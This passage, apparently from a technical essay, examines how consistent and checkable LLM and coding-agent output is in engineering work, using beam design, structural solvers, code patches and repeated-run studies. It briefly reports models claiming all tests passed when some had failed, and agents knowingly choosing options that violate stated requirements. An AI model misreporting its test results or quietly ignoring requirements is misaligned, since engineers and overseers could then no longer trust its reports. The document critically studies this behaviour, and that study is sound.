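In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents running models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents wrote the missile-defence program in three languages, and 48 programs passed the entrance test. Of these, 27 never failed on any of the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

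Most of the shared failures had one cause. Two of the program's rules test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is far bigger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly determines that they don't fit. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

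Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful, because groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined. Without it, the average for single programs would be 173.

The published numbers almost exactly match what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and voting removed every other failure. A program chosen at random would then have a 38% chance of containing the shared mistake. A group of three would have a 31% chance of having it in at least two of its programs, enough to win the vote. So voting eliminated the isolated errors of individual programs but barely reduced the shared one. Choosing a better agent would have helped more, since none of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex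 failed on any input.

All these programs came from the same specification, and Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in it. Changing the model or language doesn't remove that kind of common cause. If the beam prompt doesn't give the use of the floor, models from three companies may all base their answers on an office floor. A second method can expose that error only if it gets the floor's use from another source, such as the architect's drawings.

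## The view that trust should rest on checks, not on repeatability

An engineer who orders a beam needs it to be strong enough. Five matching answers can't establish this, but a hand calculation largely can. For an evenly loaded beam with a support at each end, the largest bending moment is the load per metre times the span squared, divided by 8. The load from the office floor, including safety factors, is about 26 kN per metre, so the moment is 26 × 6² / 8, or 117 kNm. That is too much for the IPE 240 from run 5.

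Some engineers conclude that they should check a system's output with a test, a solver or a hand calculation instead of asking whether the system repeats it. In the previous section's example, agreement between three runs raised the odds of a right answer from 3 to 1 to 7 to 1. A check that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would raise the same odds to 57 to 1, or about 98%. A check can be this good because it doesn't share the model's tendencies to err. For example, a person working from the design code has no particular reason to leave out the safety factors just because the model did.

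Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the strongest version of this argument, using formal verification. Programmers write down exactly what a program must do and then prove that it always does so, while a small piece of software checks every step of the proof. This used to be extremely laborious. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann expects AI to write such proofs cheaply, and argues that its hallucinations don't matter here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Inconsistent outputs then only cause delay. The hard part becomes writing the right specification. If the specification for a beam calculator omits the safety factors, a calculator that omits them can still be proved correct.

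### Choosing among varied attempts

When a check can tell right from wrong, differences between runs are an advantage, because if every attempt is identical there is nothing to choose between. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had two open models write 16 patches for each of 500 real software bugs, at a temperature of 1, and then compared ways of picking one patch per bug. The table shows how many bugs the chosen patches fixed.

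| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Best result on tests written by another model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Best score on a checklist written by another model | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect check | 51.4% | 65.6% |

With Qwen3-Coder, a perfect check would gain 26 points over a random choice. The checklist gained more than half of that, and the generated tests about a third. The tests beat simple similarity between patches by only 1.4 points, or seven bugs, so a mediocre check may be hardly better than agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and GPT-5 did the grading. Both are stronger than the models that wrote the patches, and an engineer with access to them might have done better by asking them to fix the bugs. For about a third of the bugs, none of Qwen3-Coder's 16 patches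 worked, so no check could have helped.

### Tolerances and calculations

Martin Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, points out that other engineers have always worked with things that vary. Structural engineers build in tolerance for what they can't measure, and process engineers plan for workers who forget a step. Software engineers have been unusual in working with machines that do the same thing every time, and Fowler suggests that language models may change that. If he is right, an inconsistent component is acceptable as long as the design around it allows for the variation.

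The comparison works well for small variations but badly for the mistakes in the beam example. European safety factors add 35% to permanent loads and 50% to imposed ones to allow for uncertainty about the loads. Run 5 left out these factors, which are themselves the tolerance. In Run 4, a beam sized for an office would need about 44% more strength to hold a crowd. Adding that much to every beam would waste a lot of steel, and the next wrong assumption could still be worse.

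Fowler's practical advice is sounder. He says engineers shouldn't ask a language model for an answer that they can calculate deterministically. They can ask it to write the code that does the calculation, but should ask more than once. If they ask a model for a number, they should ask at least three times to see how much it varies. Fowler treats repetition as one of the checks, and thinks the differences between answers can be as useful as the answers.

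A model may write a different beam calculator each time it is asked, but once an engineer has chosen and tested one, that calculator will give the same output for the same input. This is a further advantage of code, because an answer that comes straight from the model needs a new check every time.

The Institution of Structural Engineers is stricter. Its *Calculation models* advises engineers to have a person work through the method a language model suggests, and to tell the model not to do any calculations.

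### Beams: 500 runs per problem

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, tested how much difference a solver makes. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, eight problems that asked for the forces at the supports of a 10-metre beam. Four of the beams had a support at each end. The other four had one at the left end and one in the middle, leaving the right half unsupported. They moved the loads along each beam a metre at a time and repeated the same prompt 500 times at each position.

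These are the model's average scores when it answered directly, for the beams with a support at each end:

| Load | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One point load | 87.1% |
| A load spread over 1 metre | 93.6% |
| A point load and a load spread over the full length | 75.8% |
| A point load and a load spread over 1 metre | 73.1% |

Accuracy dropped sharply when the load stood directly over a support. A person would find this the easiest case, because that support carries the whole load. In one such run, the model split the load equally between the two supports. In others, it made an algebra mistake or gave a force the right size but the wrong direction. On the overhanging beams, accuracy fell below 10% in the worst case.

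Liu and colleagues then had the same model write a program that did the calculation in OpenSeesPy, a structural-analysis package. Accuracy rose above 99% on all eight problems, wherever the load was.

The improvement can't be credited to the solver alone, because the researchers also gave the model a much more detailed prompt. They tested the parts of that prompt on three further beams, where the full version scored 100%, 99.8% and 99.6%. Removing the complete worked example cut the score to 0% on all three, because the programs had missing or disordered parts and failed to run. Removing the examples of how to use particular functions cut the scores to 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3%. An engineer can at least see from a crash that something is wrong, but most of the errors in the second test came from misplaced points and loads, which a solver can process without reporting a problem.

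Two kinds of error survived in the full version. In one, the model sometimes added a support at the free end of an overhanging beam. If a 10 kN weight hangs from that end, the middle support has to push up with 20 kN and something has to hold the left end down with 10 kN, as on a seesaw. With the invented support, the solver's result is 10 kN there and zero at the other supports, so an engineer who trusted it would leave out the hold-down bolts. The usual quick check, that the support forces add up to the load, passes in both cases, so the engineer can find the mistake only by comparing the supports with the drawing.

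In the other surviving error, the model misread a load. The prompt placed a spread load from 1 to 2 metres along the beam, but the model applied it from 0 to 2 metres. With a spread load of 10 kN per metre and a point load of 10 kN, this raises the total from 20 kN to 30 kN. Adding up the loads by hand would catch the error in seconds. In both cases, the solver calculated correctly from an incorrect description of the beam.

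Members of the same group have since moved on to whole building frames. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary code to check the model's work along the way for faults such as duplicate members and unconnected points. When the code found any, it made the model try again, up to five times. Over ten runs per problem, the system got 18 of the 20 flat frames right every time and the other two right nine times each.

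In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reported an average score of 90% on three-dimensional frames. The automatic checks covered the geometry. Most of the remaining errors were ones those checks didn't cover, namely beam properties assigned to columns and loads that the model had omitted or invented. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0% when they had to write the whole input file in one go, but only 4% of GPT-5.4's files would load, and the rest were useless but couldn't mislead anyone.

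### A design loop with a calculation engine

A solver calculates forces, but somebody still has to decide whether the structure can take them. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, automated that step as well. In their system, a language model proposes a design, a calculation engine analyses it, and the results are compared with limits on deflection, stress and slenderness based on Chinese building codes. If the design breaks a limit, the model gets a list of what failed, by how much, and which way to change it. For example, the feedback may be that the deflection is 21% too large and the design should use a deeper section. The loop runs up to ten times.

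One study tested four arrangements on 44 design problems, using DeepSeek V4 as the model. Designs met the limits 56.8% of the time with a single prompt, with an agent that had access to all the tools, and with a team of five agents. Adding a loop that forced a redesign when a check failed raised the figure to 98.6%. Access to a solver therefore did not help without the loop.

| Structure | Number of problems | Team without the loop | Team with the loop |
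|---|---|---|---|
| Simple beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

Luo and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero, and the quality scores didn't vary at all when they repeated the one-shot designs. The one-shot system passed the same 25 problems every time and failed the same 19 every time, including every truss and every frame. With the loop, scores on the same problem varied by up to about 5 points out of 100, so the better system was slightly less repeatable.

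Six of the 440 runs with the loop still failed, all of them on frames. The loop could make members bigger but couldn't rearrange them. In these cases the system stopped after ten rounds, marked the design as failed and listed the limits the design still broke, which is much better than handing over a bad design without comment.

The 98.6% is only the share of designs that satisfied the checker, which also generated the feedback the model used to fix them. If the model reads 2.5 kN/m² where the client wrote 5.0, the engine will pass a beam designed for the wrong load. To catch such errors, Luo and colleagues' system shows the user a drawing with the dimensions, supports and loads before it calculates anything. But in the experiments a script clicked through the confirmation step, so the results don't show how often a person would notice a mistake.

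### Why rerunning a failed task can hide the fault

Pan argues in *The Rerun Antipattern* that rerunning an AI system after a bad answer, and carrying on if the second answer looks fine, leaves real bugs in place because many of them have a fixed cause. A tool may return out-of-date data, a search index may have a gap, or the system prompt may contain two instructions that conflict for certain requests.

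A fault like this is harder to spot when it shows up on only some runs than when it shows up on every run. Suppose an agent looks up beam strengths in an out-of-date table on 40% of its runs and in the current one on the rest. After a bad result, each rerun has a 60% chance of looking fine, and three reruns have a 94% chance of producing at least one good result. The engineer blames bad luck and closes the ticket, but the old table will still affect 40% of future runs.

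Pan doesn't object to planned repeat runs. An engineer who writes down that a step should fail in about 30% of cases, then does ten runs to check, learns something about how common the fault is. To find the cause, Pan recommends starting with the full record of the failed run, including what the model read and what each tool returned. In the example, that record would show the old table straight away.

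### What checks miss

Many engineering decisions have no easy check. No solver can determine what a floor is for, or whether the client would be better off with a column in the middle of the room. In *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for the federation Engineers Europe, Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which means checking whether a result is correct, from validation, which means checking whether it suits its purpose. Most automatic checks do only verification.

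Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, retells a story about a company that saved $50 million by letting software decide when to replace its machines' air filters. The software had learned from machines in the desert, where filters collect dust. The company's machines were in the Arctic, where filters collect mosquitoes, which rot and can catch fire. The fires reportedly cost $100 billion, which is hard to believe, but the mistake is realistic. A check on whether the company was replacing fewer filters would have passed.

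Tests also cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the official tests but scored badly on their checklists. They had GPT-5 review the complaints, and it judged 54% worthwhile, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input. The other 46% included redundant or overly specific demands. Another model's opinion isn't proof that the 54% were real defects, but it is a reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a patch is correct.

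The problem gets worse when one model writes both the program and its tests. If it leaves the beam job's safety factors out of both, the program will return 82 kNm, the tests will expect 82 kNm, and they will pass. In *Recent Changes*, Fowler (2026) summarises Matteo Vaccari's remedy, which is to keep the expected results in plain data that people can read and coding agents can't easily alter. People also have to run the tests themselves, because Fowler has seen models report that all tests passed when some had failed.

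### Reviewers tire

When no automatic check exists, a person has to review the output, and AI systems can produce work faster than people can read it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report fatigue from the extra reviewing, and the study links it to shallow and missed reviews.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in open-source projects during 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Yu and colleagues emphasise a larger rise, from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest. But the latest tenth may come mostly from the people who reviewed most, who could have been more lenient all along, so the smaller rise is the safer estimate. Comments per review fell by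 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had started checking less carefully. They admit that the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. They count the drop in comments against that explanation, but better code would also attract fewer comments.

Some evidence from one company suggests that lax review did little harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares what developers did after merging AI-written and other changes. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to fix a bug, but also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear excess of bug fixes. The data didn't link fixes to the changes that caused the bugs, so this is weak evidence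 either way.

### The check has to be repeatable too

Suppose another language model reviews the beam designs and wrongly approves an undersized beam one time in ten. If the system resubmits the same design after every rejection, the chance of an approval within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Luo and colleagues' loop could also run ten times, but it avoids this risk because their checker does the same calculation each time and gives the same result for the same design. People who base their trust on checks therefore still need repeatable behaviour, but from the checker instead of the designer.

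The checker also has to be right, so Luo and colleagues tested their calculation engine on ten standard problems before using it. For simple beams, its results had to be within 1% of the textbook solution. For most of the harder structures, they compared its results with those from a separate commercial program and allowed an error of 2% to 3%.

A model used as a reviewer needs the same treatment, and there is rarely a textbook solution to compare its verdicts with. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces random mistakes but not consistent errors. IStructE says that language models can't currently serve as independent checkers. For the more demanding checks on British road structures, it says that the checking engineer shouldn't use the model that helped with the design, or any tool built on it, because both may have the same blind spots. This can be hard to follow because many company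 tools are commercial models under another name.

An engineer who wants to use a model reviewer anyway can start by testing it on designs with known faults. One could be the IPE 240 with the missing safety factors, and another a beam designed for office loads but placed under a dance floor, with the architect's drawings attached. The engineer should submit each one several times, mixed in with sound designs. A reviewer that approves the IPE 240 in one run out of five shouldn't release a beam on its own, and certainly not inside a loop that resubmits a design until it is approved.

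## Whether disagreement points to the prompt or to the model

When runs disagree, the prompt may have left something open, or the system may handle a clear prompt unreliably, and the two problems need different remedies. In the beam job, a clearer brief would have fixed run 4, which relied on a guess about the floor's use because the brief didn't state it. It would not have fixed run 5, which left out the safety factors.

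A prompt is underspecified if it leaves open a choice that affects the result. Separate runs may then fill the gap with different assumptions, often without stating them. An engineer who blames the model for this may spend weeks comparing models when the architect has the missing fact. The opposite mistake is to keep rewriting a prompt that was already clear.

### How much disagreement comes from the prompt

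Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The agents used simulated tools, such as email and calendars, that always returned the same data for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Agreement between runs on what the agents typed into the tools averaged 0.52 for the vague tasks and 0.72 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on which tools to use and in what order was also lower for the vague tasks (0.79 against 0.89).

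The score for tool inputs is the number of inputs two runs share, divided by the number of distinct inputs across both runs. If two runs send an email to the same person with the same subject but different text, they share two of four distinct inputs and score 0.5, even if both emails mean the same thing. Some of the measured disagreement is therefore harmless.

Only four tasks were vague, and they were different jobs from the clear ones, so vagueness may not explain the whole gap. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The data don't support Yagubyan's conclusion that clarifying tasks does more for consistency than changing models. The most and least consistent models scored 0.81 and 0.57 for tool inputs, a wider gap than between clear and vague tasks. The published effect sizes use different scales. On a common scale, task clarity and choice of model each account for roughly 8 or 9% of the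 variation.

Yagubyan also found that where a model's runs used similar sequences of tools, 90% of them were right, compared with 61% where the sequences varied more. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a run generally had to use every required tool to be marked right, so skipping one lowered both accuracy and similarity. Agreement on tool inputs didn't predict success, and Yagubyan calls variation in them benign. That may be true of the wording of emails, but not of the beam, where run 4 followed the same procedure as run 1 with a different number.

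A fairer test gives the models the same task in a clear and an ambiguous version. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test with 1,304 programming tasks, each rewritten in four ambiguous ways. One rewrite asks for a program that removes duplicate occurrences from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, a reasonable program could return either 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3. Each model wrote five programs per version. The table shows how often two programs for the same request got different test results, on the tasks whose rewrites people had checked.

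| Model | Clear request | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 | 17% | 21% |

Ambiguity doubled GPT-4's disagreement, so about half of its conflicts on ambiguous requests would probably have happened even if the requests had been clear. That share was about four-fifths for Claude 3.5 and about a quarter for Qwen. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones will have different rates. But the share varies so much between models that disagreement alone is weak evidence of a bad prompt.

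### When every choice is defensible

Many real jobs, unlike programming puzzles, have no official answer. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 coding agents the same instructions and the same ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked alone on six questions, including whether daily trading volume had changed.

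| How agents measured volume | Agents | Median change per year | Spread of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 90 | +6.1% | 0.25 points |
| In shares | 60 | −4.6% | 0.11 points |
| All agents together | 150 | +5.8% | 10.7 points |

Both groups of agents are right. The fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so people were trading fewer shares for more money. Agents that measured volume the same way, whether in shares or in money, hardly disagree. Someone who took only the majority answer would have learned that volume was growing, but not that the number of shares traded was falling.

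The agents agreed much more closely when the instructions defined the measure. All 150 found that the quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) had fallen, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 0.43 points. They agreed less on a second kind of spread, which the instructions defined without specifying whether large trades should count for more than small ones. The middle half of those estimates spanned 5.3 points.

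Grouping agents by a single choice isn't always enough, either. The agents used one of two statistical measures to judge whether the market had become more efficient, but results still varied widely among agents that used the same measure. Within one group, the median was +1.6% or −0.6% a year, depending on whether the agents took the absolute value of the measure or kept its sign. The agents agreed closely only after Gao and Xiao also separated them by that choice and by the time interval they used.

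Cui and Alexander (2026) found a similar pattern in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, using a task that a junior analyst might get. The models had to combine 12 years of government appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, work out how often people were reappointed, and run a regression on the result. The study tested six models with two styles of prompt at four temperatures, and ran each of the 48 configurations ten times.

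The estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the data was prepared differently from run to run. The runs left out different files, treated missing department names differently, or sorted the records in ways that changed which appointment counted as a person's first. These differences appeared even at temperature zero. In most runs the regression showed no real relationship, but a few produced results that someone could have reported as a real relationship.

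The same experiment has a clear example of a system fault. Gemini 3 Flash finished every run when it got the whole job in one prompt but none when it got the job in stages, because its code for the second stage always mishandled a file path. This consistent failure had nothing to do with the choices that divided the other runs.

A better model won't necessarily remove this kind of disagreement, because people disagree in the same way. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that AI agents reproduce much of the variation in analysis found among human researchers.

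### Assumptions that the agent could have checked

Gao and Xiao argue that if agents without human quirks still disagree, the variation must come from the research question. Their results on market efficiency complicate this, because 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one measure and every Opus agent chose the other. The prompt left the choice open, but the model determined how often agents chose each measure. So it is often better to ask who can fix the problem than whether the prompt or the model caused it.

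A reasonable rule is to blame the model when the agent could have found the missing information. If an agent is choosing I-beams for a room and the project folder contains a drawing that labels the room "dance hall", a run that assumes an office has made a mistake, however vague the prompt was. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on reusing published neuroscience data, describes this as one of the main types of failure. Agents made wrong assumptions about what the data meant without checking the data, its documentation or the analysis code. Most errors in that test showed up as variation between repeated runs, so an engineer who blamed every split result on the prompt would have excused many careless mistakes.

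Agents also violate requirements that the prompt states. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a choice that meets a requirement, then settle on one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. Adding detail to the prompt is unlikely to help, because the requirement was already in it. The engineer has to read the agent's reasoning to see that it noticed the requirement and chose not to follow it.

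### Why the system often doesn't ask

This would be easier if the system asked a question whenever the prompt left something important open. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could at least recognise such prompts. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the requests that contained a word with two meanings, but only about half of its flags were right. There was one clear request for every ambiguous one, so it must have flagged nearly all the clear ones too, and an engineer would learn very little from its flags.

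Models tend to fill gaps in a prompt silently when nobody tells them to look for any. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming tasks. These included units, rounding rules, tie-breaking rules and what to do when there is no valid answer, which engineers also leave out of briefs. The models often made an assumption and wrote code that solved the wrong problem. Letting them reason for longer improved their code but hardly improved their ability to spot what was missing.

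In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) ran a similar test on eleven coding agents. The best, GPT-5-Coder, identified 66% of the missing technical constraints in its first reply and recovered 95% over a longer conversation. Li and colleagues present it as a strong coder that lacks communication skills, which is odd because it came first on most of their communication measures. The first-reply figure matters more for a repeated-run test, because nobody is there to continue the conversation.

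Whether an agent asks the user a question also depends on the software around the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on underspecified instructions for managing servers. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex software and in 10.5% under another program, OpenCode. Another agent, running on Claude Haiku, asked more often as the goal became vaguer, in up to 63% of runs, but in only 50% at the vaguest level. This is probably because a missing server name gives the agent something specific to ask about, while a very vague goal doesn't. An agent that asks nothing may therefore have been given either a clear prompt or a very vague one.

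### Turning the disagreement into a question

Engineers can use the disagreement itself to find what the prompt left out. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built an early version of this for code:

1. The model writes several programs for the same request.
2. Software runs them all on the same generated inputs.
3. If the outputs differ, the software groups the programs by what they do.
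4. The model compares one program from each group and writes questions about the difference.
5. The user's answers go into the request, and the model writes the final program.

For the prompt "write a function to sort a list of elements", some of the generated programs sorted in ascending order and others in descending order, so the only clarifying question was which order to use. Another tool, which didn't compare programs, generated five questions, including which programming language to use, even though the request was already written in Python.

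ClarifyGPT judged 140 of 427 short problems to be ambiguous. When ten people answered its questions, GPT-4's success rate rose from 71% to 81%, a gain of about 42 problems. This is a good result, but the people could see the tests that the final program had to pass, so some of their answers may have told the model how to pass them as well as what the request meant.

The method also assumes that disagreement means the request is ambiguous. In the Yang experiment, on clear requests, 14% of the pairs of GPT-4 programs conflicted, so ClarifyGPT would ask the user to settle some differences caused by bugs. For the beam, it might ask whether to apply the safety factors, which would alarm an engineer.

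Reading the answers helps show whether disagreement comes from an unclear prompt or from gaps in the model's knowledge. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) used a second model to read ten answers to each question and classify why they differed. When the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers gave Robert Borden and others gave Arthur Meighen. The question was unclear because Meighen replaced Borden that July. When the question was how energy changes form in a torch, half the answers started with electrical energy because the model lacked reliable knowledge that a battery stores chemical energy. Clarifying the questions and asking again sharply reduced the disagreement where the second model had attributed it to the question, but most of it remained where the second model had attributed it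 to missing knowledge. The models tested were already old and weak at the time.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) puts the same idea into a formula. It measures spread with entropy, which is 0 bits when all the answers match and 1 bit when they split evenly between two. Then

entropy of all answers = share due to the unclear request + average entropy after clarification

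Suppose half the clarifications of the original beam prompt specify an office floor and half specify a hall for crowds, and that 20% of runs in each case omit the safety factors. Office runs give an IPE 270, or an IPE 240 without the factors. Hall runs give an IPE 300, or an IPE 270 without them. The entropy of all the answers is 1.36 bits, and the average entropy after clarification is 0.72 bits. Under the formula, the difference of 0.64 bits is due to the prompt.

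That is too low, because a choice between two equally likely uses carries one full bit of uncertainty. The formula misses some of it because different mistakes and assumptions can lead to the same beam. A correct office run calculates a moment of 117 kNm, and a hall run without safety factors gets 116 kNm. Both runs choose the same beam, which is far too weak for a hall.

In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) prove that an ambiguous request can look clear whenever different readings lead to the same answer. A clear request can also look ambiguous if a model answers two equivalent wordings differently. The researchers recommend having a model list the possible meanings of a request, without answering it, and measuring how varied those meanings are. This detected ambiguous requests slightly better than comparing answers did, with an average AUROC of 0.63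 against 0.61, and used much less compute. Guessing would score 0.5, so neither method is good enough to use without a person, though the argument for comparing assumptions as well as answers still holds.

### Diagnosing the beam

Suppose the engineer tells the system that the floor is for an office, with an imposed load of 2.5 kN/m², and now wants the beam to be stiff enough as well as strong enough. The engineer still hasn't said whether the ends of the beam are pinned, which lets them rotate, or built in, which stops them rotating and cuts the largest moment by a third. The engineer also hasn't said which country's load factors to use, though these differ only slightly, or whether the limit on sag applies to the imposed load alone or to the total load.

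The prompt requires each run to list these assumptions. Here are eight invented runs, with realistic numbers:

| Run | Ends | Factors (permanent, imposed) | Sag limit | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pinned | 1.35, 1.5 | Imposed load, span/360 | IPE 270 |
| 2 | Pinned | 1.35, 1.5 | Imposed load, span/360 | IPE 270 |
| 3 | Pinned | 1.25, 1.5 | Imposed load, span/360 | IPE 270 |
| 4 | Pinned | 1.35, 1.5 | Total load, span/250 | IPE 300 |
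| 5 | Pinned | 1.35, 1.5 | Total load, span/250 | IPE 300 |
| 6 | Built in | 1.35, 1.5 | Imposed load, span/360 | IPE 220 |
| 7 | Pinned | None | Imposed load, span/360 | IPE 240 |
| 8 | Pinned | None | Total load, span/250 | IPE 300 |

The agreement rate is only 3 in 8, but grouping the runs by their assumptions makes it easier to understand. Runs 4 and 5 used a stricter sag limit than runs 1 to 3, and an engineer could defend either limit. Run 3 used a factor that British rules often allow, and it made no difference to the beam. Run 6's beam is fine if its ends are built in, but with ordinary bolted connections it has only about two-thirds of the strength it needs. Runs 7 and 8 left out the safety factors, although no brief allowed this.

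The engineer then writes the choices into the brief (pinned ends, factors of 1.35 and 1.5, and a sag of at most span/360 under the imposed load) and does eight fresh runs. Rewriting the brief is better than adding answers at the end of the old conversation. In the Fang experiment, models did slightly worse with a list of questions and answers than with a complete request.

Suppose seven of the eight new runs choose an IPE 270, and the other omits the safety factors again and chooses an IPE 240. The disagreement about supports and sag came from the brief, since it disappeared when the brief specified them. Omitting the safety factors is a fault in the system, and the engineer should deal with it by having code do the calculation or by checking the moment by hand. Eight runs are too few to show whether this fault has become rarer, because one failure in eight is compatible with a true rate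 anywhere from under 1% to 53%.

Even if all eight new runs had applied the safety factors, the engineer couldn't blame the old brief for the earlier omissions, because a competent engineer applies them without being told. The new brief gave the numbers, which the system should have known, so the system may leave them out again on the next job. A more careful test first adds only what an engineer couldn't have known, such as the type of connection, the sag limit and which country's rules apply. If some runs still leave out the factors, the system is at fault.

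The choice of sag limit can also hide the fault. If the limit is span/250 on the total load, stiffness determines the beam size, so every run gives an IPE 300, as run 8 does, whether or not it applies the factors. The agreement rate on beam size would be 100%, but the calculated moments would still be about 117 kNm with the factors and 83 kNm without them.

### When every run makes the same assumption

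The procedure starts from disagreement, so it can't reveal an assumption that all the runs share. If all five runs of the original beam prompt had assumed an office and applied the safety factors, they would have agreed on an IPE 270, and the engineer would have had no reason to ask whether the client was building a dance hall.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao repeated the trading experiment with 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models. Of these, 34 measured volume in shares, and the spread of the middle half of the estimates fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. The question was as ambiguous as before, but someone who ran only these agents would have seen a near-consensus. The one agent that measured volume in dollars would have looked like an outlier, although its estimate of 5.8% growth a year was close to those of the Claude agents that had made the same choice.

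All 150 Claude agents measured change by fitting a straight trend line. In an earlier study of human finance researchers, 58% of the teams instead used the change from one period to the next. The instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend line by asking for an average change per year.

Sometimes the shared assumption comes from the computer. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes giving four models the same programming prompts on Windows and on Linux. When the prompt didn't name a technology, several models chose Microsoft's .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Agents also skipped login checks and simplified error handling in folders with names like "poc" (proof of concept). A specific enough prompt overrode these influences. Ten runs on one laptop can all agree because of these influences, and the engineer will find out only by running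 the job on a different machine.

Letting the runs see each other's work makes the problem worse. Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five highest-rated reports and let them revise their own reports. Of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Within each group the estimates then matched almost perfectly, but the agents had mostly copied a report without any reason to think its measure was better.

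Engineers can look for shared assumptions by deliberately changing them. In the beam job, changing the floor from an office to a hall changes the beam, so the engineer has to ask the client how the floor will be used. Changing the permanent load factor from 1.35 to 1.25 doesn't change the beam, so checking that factor can wait. This method works even when every run agrees, because the engineer supplies the variation.

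Gao and Xiao automated a version of this for ten published business and economics studies. One agent listed the choices that each analysis depended on, and another rejected the indefensible options. A third agent programmed combinations of the remaining options, 1,755 in all, and a script calculated the result of each. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the original definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. The agents cost between $28 and $96 per study, which is little compared with the cost of a wrongly designed beam. The method tests only the choices that the agent lists, so somebody who knows the building should read the list and add what is missing.

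## How consistent AI systems are on engineering tasks

The beam runs described so far were invented, but several research groups have repeated tasks in structural analysis, software, circuit design and hazard analysis with real AI systems and published how often the results changed. Most ran each task only two or three times, which is enough to estimate how often results change across a whole set of tasks, but not to say much about any single task.

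### Structural analysis: steady average, unsteady tasks

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 150 structural-engineering jobs in three sets of 50. In the first set, the request contains everything the agent needs to analyse a beam, truss or frame. In the second, the request has a problem, such as a missing dimension or two conflicting requirements, and the agent should ask about it, recover, or decline to run the analysis. In the third, the agent has to build a model of the structure from an image or a CAD file.

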